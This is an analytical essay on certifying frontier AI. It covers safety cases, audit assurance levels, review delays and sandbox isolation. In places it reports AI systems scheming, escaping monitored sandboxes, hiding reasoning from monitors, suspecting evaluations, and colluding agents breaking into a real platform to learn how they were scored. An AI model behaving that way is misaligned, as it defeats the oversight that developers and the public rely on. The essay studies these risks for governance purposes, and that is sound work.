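In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases in time for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually any job a person can do remotely. He proposed that a safety case should show a total chance of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If companies built this kind of AI within four years, he gave them less than a 20% chance of producing such a safety case.

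The first obstacle is security. A company would have to protect its model from theft even if the world's most capable state made stealing it a top priority. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

The second is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Good test results are weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 15% chance that all the available evidence would be favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%.

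The risk must fall by another factor of 12 to get from 3% to 0.25% (Greenblatt gives 13). Part of this could come from control, meaning safeguards that stop even a scheming model from doing serious harm. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction was infeasible at a cost a competitive company could bear, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction was. If these chances don't depend on the evidence about scheming, the chance of getting both favourable evidence and a tenfold reduction is 15% × 60% = 9%. Even then, the remaining risk would be 0.3%, slightly above 0.25%.

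AI could speed up the safety research. On Greenblatt's optimistic assumptions, AI makes research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. That adds 11 years of work (2 + 9), which he halves to allow for delays and rounds up to about six. But most of the gain comes from the second year's systems, and before using them the company would need a safety case showing that they would not sabotage the research.

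Finally, Greenblatt expected companies to go ahead without a safety case. A company that paused long enough to produce one would stop for many years and lose its place at the frontier. He also thought a comparatively careful company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful companies. He doubted companies would stop even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of catastrophe every year.

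The conclusion is sensitive to the probabilities, which are one person's judgments. Someone who put the chance of scheming at 1% after the same favourable evidence would need only the fourfold reduction, which Greenblatt thought 75% likely to be feasible. Greenblatt acknowledges that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Two competent assessors could therefore read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions, which is a problem for any regulator.

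His prediction about companies depends less on such numbers. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton was about to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, but had seen the pressure from inside a company with a reputation for caution.

### Keeping the established thresholds

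Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a foundation model should stay out of weapon systems and power grids unless someone can show that it meets the safety threshold for them. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms such as "safety case" while weakening the methods behind them.

Khlaaf and Myers West do not think competition with China justifies lowering the safety threshold. Chauncey Starr worked on the atomic bomb and developed his risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union, yet he left decisions about acceptable risk to democratic institutions. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Waymo's record suggests that their position is too strict for some uses, since comparing injuries in its cars' crashes with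 those in human drivers' crashes gave useful evidence. But no comparable count exists for AI that advises military commanders.

They call existential risk speculative, and would probably object to a technologist such as Greenblatt choosing a threshold for it. Still, his figure is close to Starr's upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, or a 0.01% annual risk per person. A 0.25% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, spread over 25 years, would give each person the same annual risk. However, Starr's proposed design target was at least a thousand times lower, and Greenblatt's figure is for one company, though he would ideally have the whole industry share a budget of that size.

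The two positions are compatible, because Greenblatt predicts what companies can do, while Khlaaf and Myers West argue about what society should accept. If both are right, frontier models will stay out of the most critical uses until someone finds a better method, and nobody knows how long that will take.

They disagree more about competition. Greenblatt argues that a careful company has reason to continue because its rivals will continue anyway. A rule that binds every company in a country removes that reason when the rivals are domestic, but not when they are foreign. He set aside a pause imposed on everyone because he thought it unlikely.

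### Evidence from before deployment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that developers make the task harder by starting too late. Most safety cases about alignment are made when a model is ready for deployment, and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many steps. AI developers could similarly change a model's training so that it learns less about biological weapons, or consider the risks of an architecture with unreadable reasoning before building it. They could collect this evidence while building the model, which would shorten the time-to-certify.

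Greenblatt argues that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. The paper responds that, in safety engineering, a safety case is supposed to bring together evidence about risks throughout development.

This is a good description of how developers should work, but it does not solve the problem of scheming. Engineers understand how a bird damages a fan blade and can design against that damage. Nobody knows well enough which training decisions would produce a scheming model, so careful decisions reduce that risk by an unknown amount.

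### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine AI companies at one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very rough, and the last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Time | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of the model with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
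| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

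The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AAL-1 audit would cost roughly twice as much as a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 did in 2006. Even a cost of several million dollars a year would be less than Garmin's estimate for getting one cockpit instrument fully approved.

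Time matters more. If an AAL-1 audit takes one month and a company has a new model audited every two months, the average lag is two months, or about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the current rate of progress. If an AAL-2 audit takes six months and is done every six months, the average lag is nine months, or about 10 points. AAL-3 could shorten the lag, because auditors who watch a model's training have much less to do afterward.

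But the levels measure how well auditors can check a company's account of itself. AAL-4 is meant to detect a company that actively deceives its auditors, which is a different problem from detecting a model that deceives its developer. If the company admits that it cannot rule out scheming by its model, even a perfect audit can only confirm that the admission is accurate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

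Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would be very unlikely to go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic estimates the risk instead of proving that it is below a fixed limit. Greenblatt had recommended much the same for companies that will go ahead anyway.

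Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

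If a model is considered safe because it can't do much harm, the evidence for that doesn't apply to a more capable model. Incremental credit can't help much, because each new model changes the main support for the safety argument. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed 20 days later.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas AAL-1 auditors would have tested the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

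METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The main findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from this report because it did not want to help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence.

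Outside review can still improve a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### Models that are harder to watch

If a developer cannot show in advance that a model will behave well, it can monitor the model and block harmful actions. In aviation, a runtime monitor is simple enough to verify, but an AI agent's monitor is typically another frontier model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor is therefore as hard to verify as the agent.

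AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might erode. AISI's tests have since confirmed the trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitors that read written reasoning will miss more as models become able to do more without writing it down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long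 texts.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The results suggest a worrying trend, but they don't show how often released models escape, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

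In another AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. It now looks harder both to rule out scheming and to control a scheming model than it did when Greenblatt wrote. Tools that examine a model's internal activity might eventually compensate, but the more advanced ones are still experimental.

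### How long the 2026 reviews took

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

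The table converts these delays into index points at the current rate of progress. METR's reviews did not delay any release, so their rows show roughly how much delay they would have added if the law had required them before release. One of these reviews, METR (2026), covers Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Review or delay | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 19 days | 0.7 |
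| Longest government access before release | 30 days | 1.2 |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's first version | 29 days | 1.1 |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, from publication of the risk report | 67 days | 2.6 |
| METR on automated research, from publication of the risk report | 83 days | 3.2 |

These times are short by the standards of other industries. Thirty days is about as long as FDA takes for a Special 510(k).

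However, the US reviews may have been short because they required little evidence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the government was still keeping the details of its testing framework secret in early November, so the public cannot judge what evidence it required. The reviews are therefore weak evidence of how long a high-assurance review would take.

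### Where users could go

There seem to be no published figures on what Anthropic's customers did during the 19 days. Most of them probably switched to older Anthropic models or to competitors' models, none of which had high assurance either.

Open-weight models are another option. Anyone can download their parameters and run them, so a regulator cannot withdraw copies that people already have. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. An older estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025), put the average lag at around three months.

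If open models still trail the frontier by roughly three months, reviews that take longer than that may push users towards unreviewed open models. A user who waits 30 days for a reviewed model still gets a better model than the best open one. But if reviewed models trail the frontier by nine months, as in the AAL-2 example, an unreviewed open model will usually be more capable. Price and privacy also influence the choice, and many organisations would obey a rule against unreviewed models. Still, a rule that leaves reviewed models far behind open ones would be much harder to enforce.

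CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of attackers who use cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This is weak evidence that delaying commercial models pushes users to alternatives, because attackers also want low prices and no safeguards. But it shows that a strict rule for commercial models would not reach some of the most dangerous users.

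Developers' staff can use a new model while the public waits for its release, and AISI warns that risks are now emerging during development. A rule that applies only to public release would leave the most capable unverified systems in use inside the companies that built them.

### Credit for "similarly safe" models

Reviews could be shorter if developers did not have to start again with each model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, offers a form of incremental credit. For each type of catastrophic risk, a company may compare its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, so it will usually be one of the company's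 own.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

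The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise generally requires for that risk.

If a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its best model, and it scores lower on tests of biological knowledge, the company can reuse its earlier evidence about biological weapons. If its next flagship model scores much higher on those tests, the company needs a new evaluation. The rule therefore saves the most work on models behind the frontier and the least on frontier models, where critics worry most about delay.

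The code compares test results, as FDA's change control plans do. But Fibresolve's test measured how often the software gave the right answer about real patients, while a benchmark of dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do if asked, not what it will do. Two models with the same scores could have different hidden goals, and the third condition helps only if the company has some sign of the difference.

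A model can also become more dangerous without retraining. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of a company connecting a model to a new tool or relaxing a safety filter. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when such a change undermines an assumption behind them. This would make incremental credit more trustworthy, though a company that changed its products every week would need much of the checking to be automatic.

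### Agents that break out

Avionics partitions contain programs that may fail but do not search the operating system for weaknesses that would let them escape. Engineers can therefore study the ways one program might accidentally disturb another, for example when a maintenance recorder gets stuck in a loop. An AI agent, however, can try one way of escaping after another if that would help it with its task.

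In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

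So the partitions failed to isolate the agents from each other or from the outside world. The Orange Book had already addressed part of this problem by requiring a search for covert channels between separated programs. Copies of an AI model can fail together, as identical avionics modules can, but they can also cooperate.

Isolation can also fail without any effort by the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after an earlier search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

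Security failures in test environments can also delay certification. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October.

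Stronger partitions are possible, as seL4 showed on Boeing's helicopter. But a proof about the kernel would not have prevented Anthropic's problem, because someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. Such a proof also cannot make a permitted connection safe. The helicopter's mission software could check the camera's data because its designers knew what valid data looked like, but an agent's emails and the programs it writes are much harder to check.

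Partitioning works best for AI tasks that need few connections and produce results that are easy to check. A model that writes mathematical proofs, for example, could run without internet access and send its work only to a small, verified proof checker. But an agent that manages a company's computers needs broad access, and its mistakes may do damage before anyone can check them.
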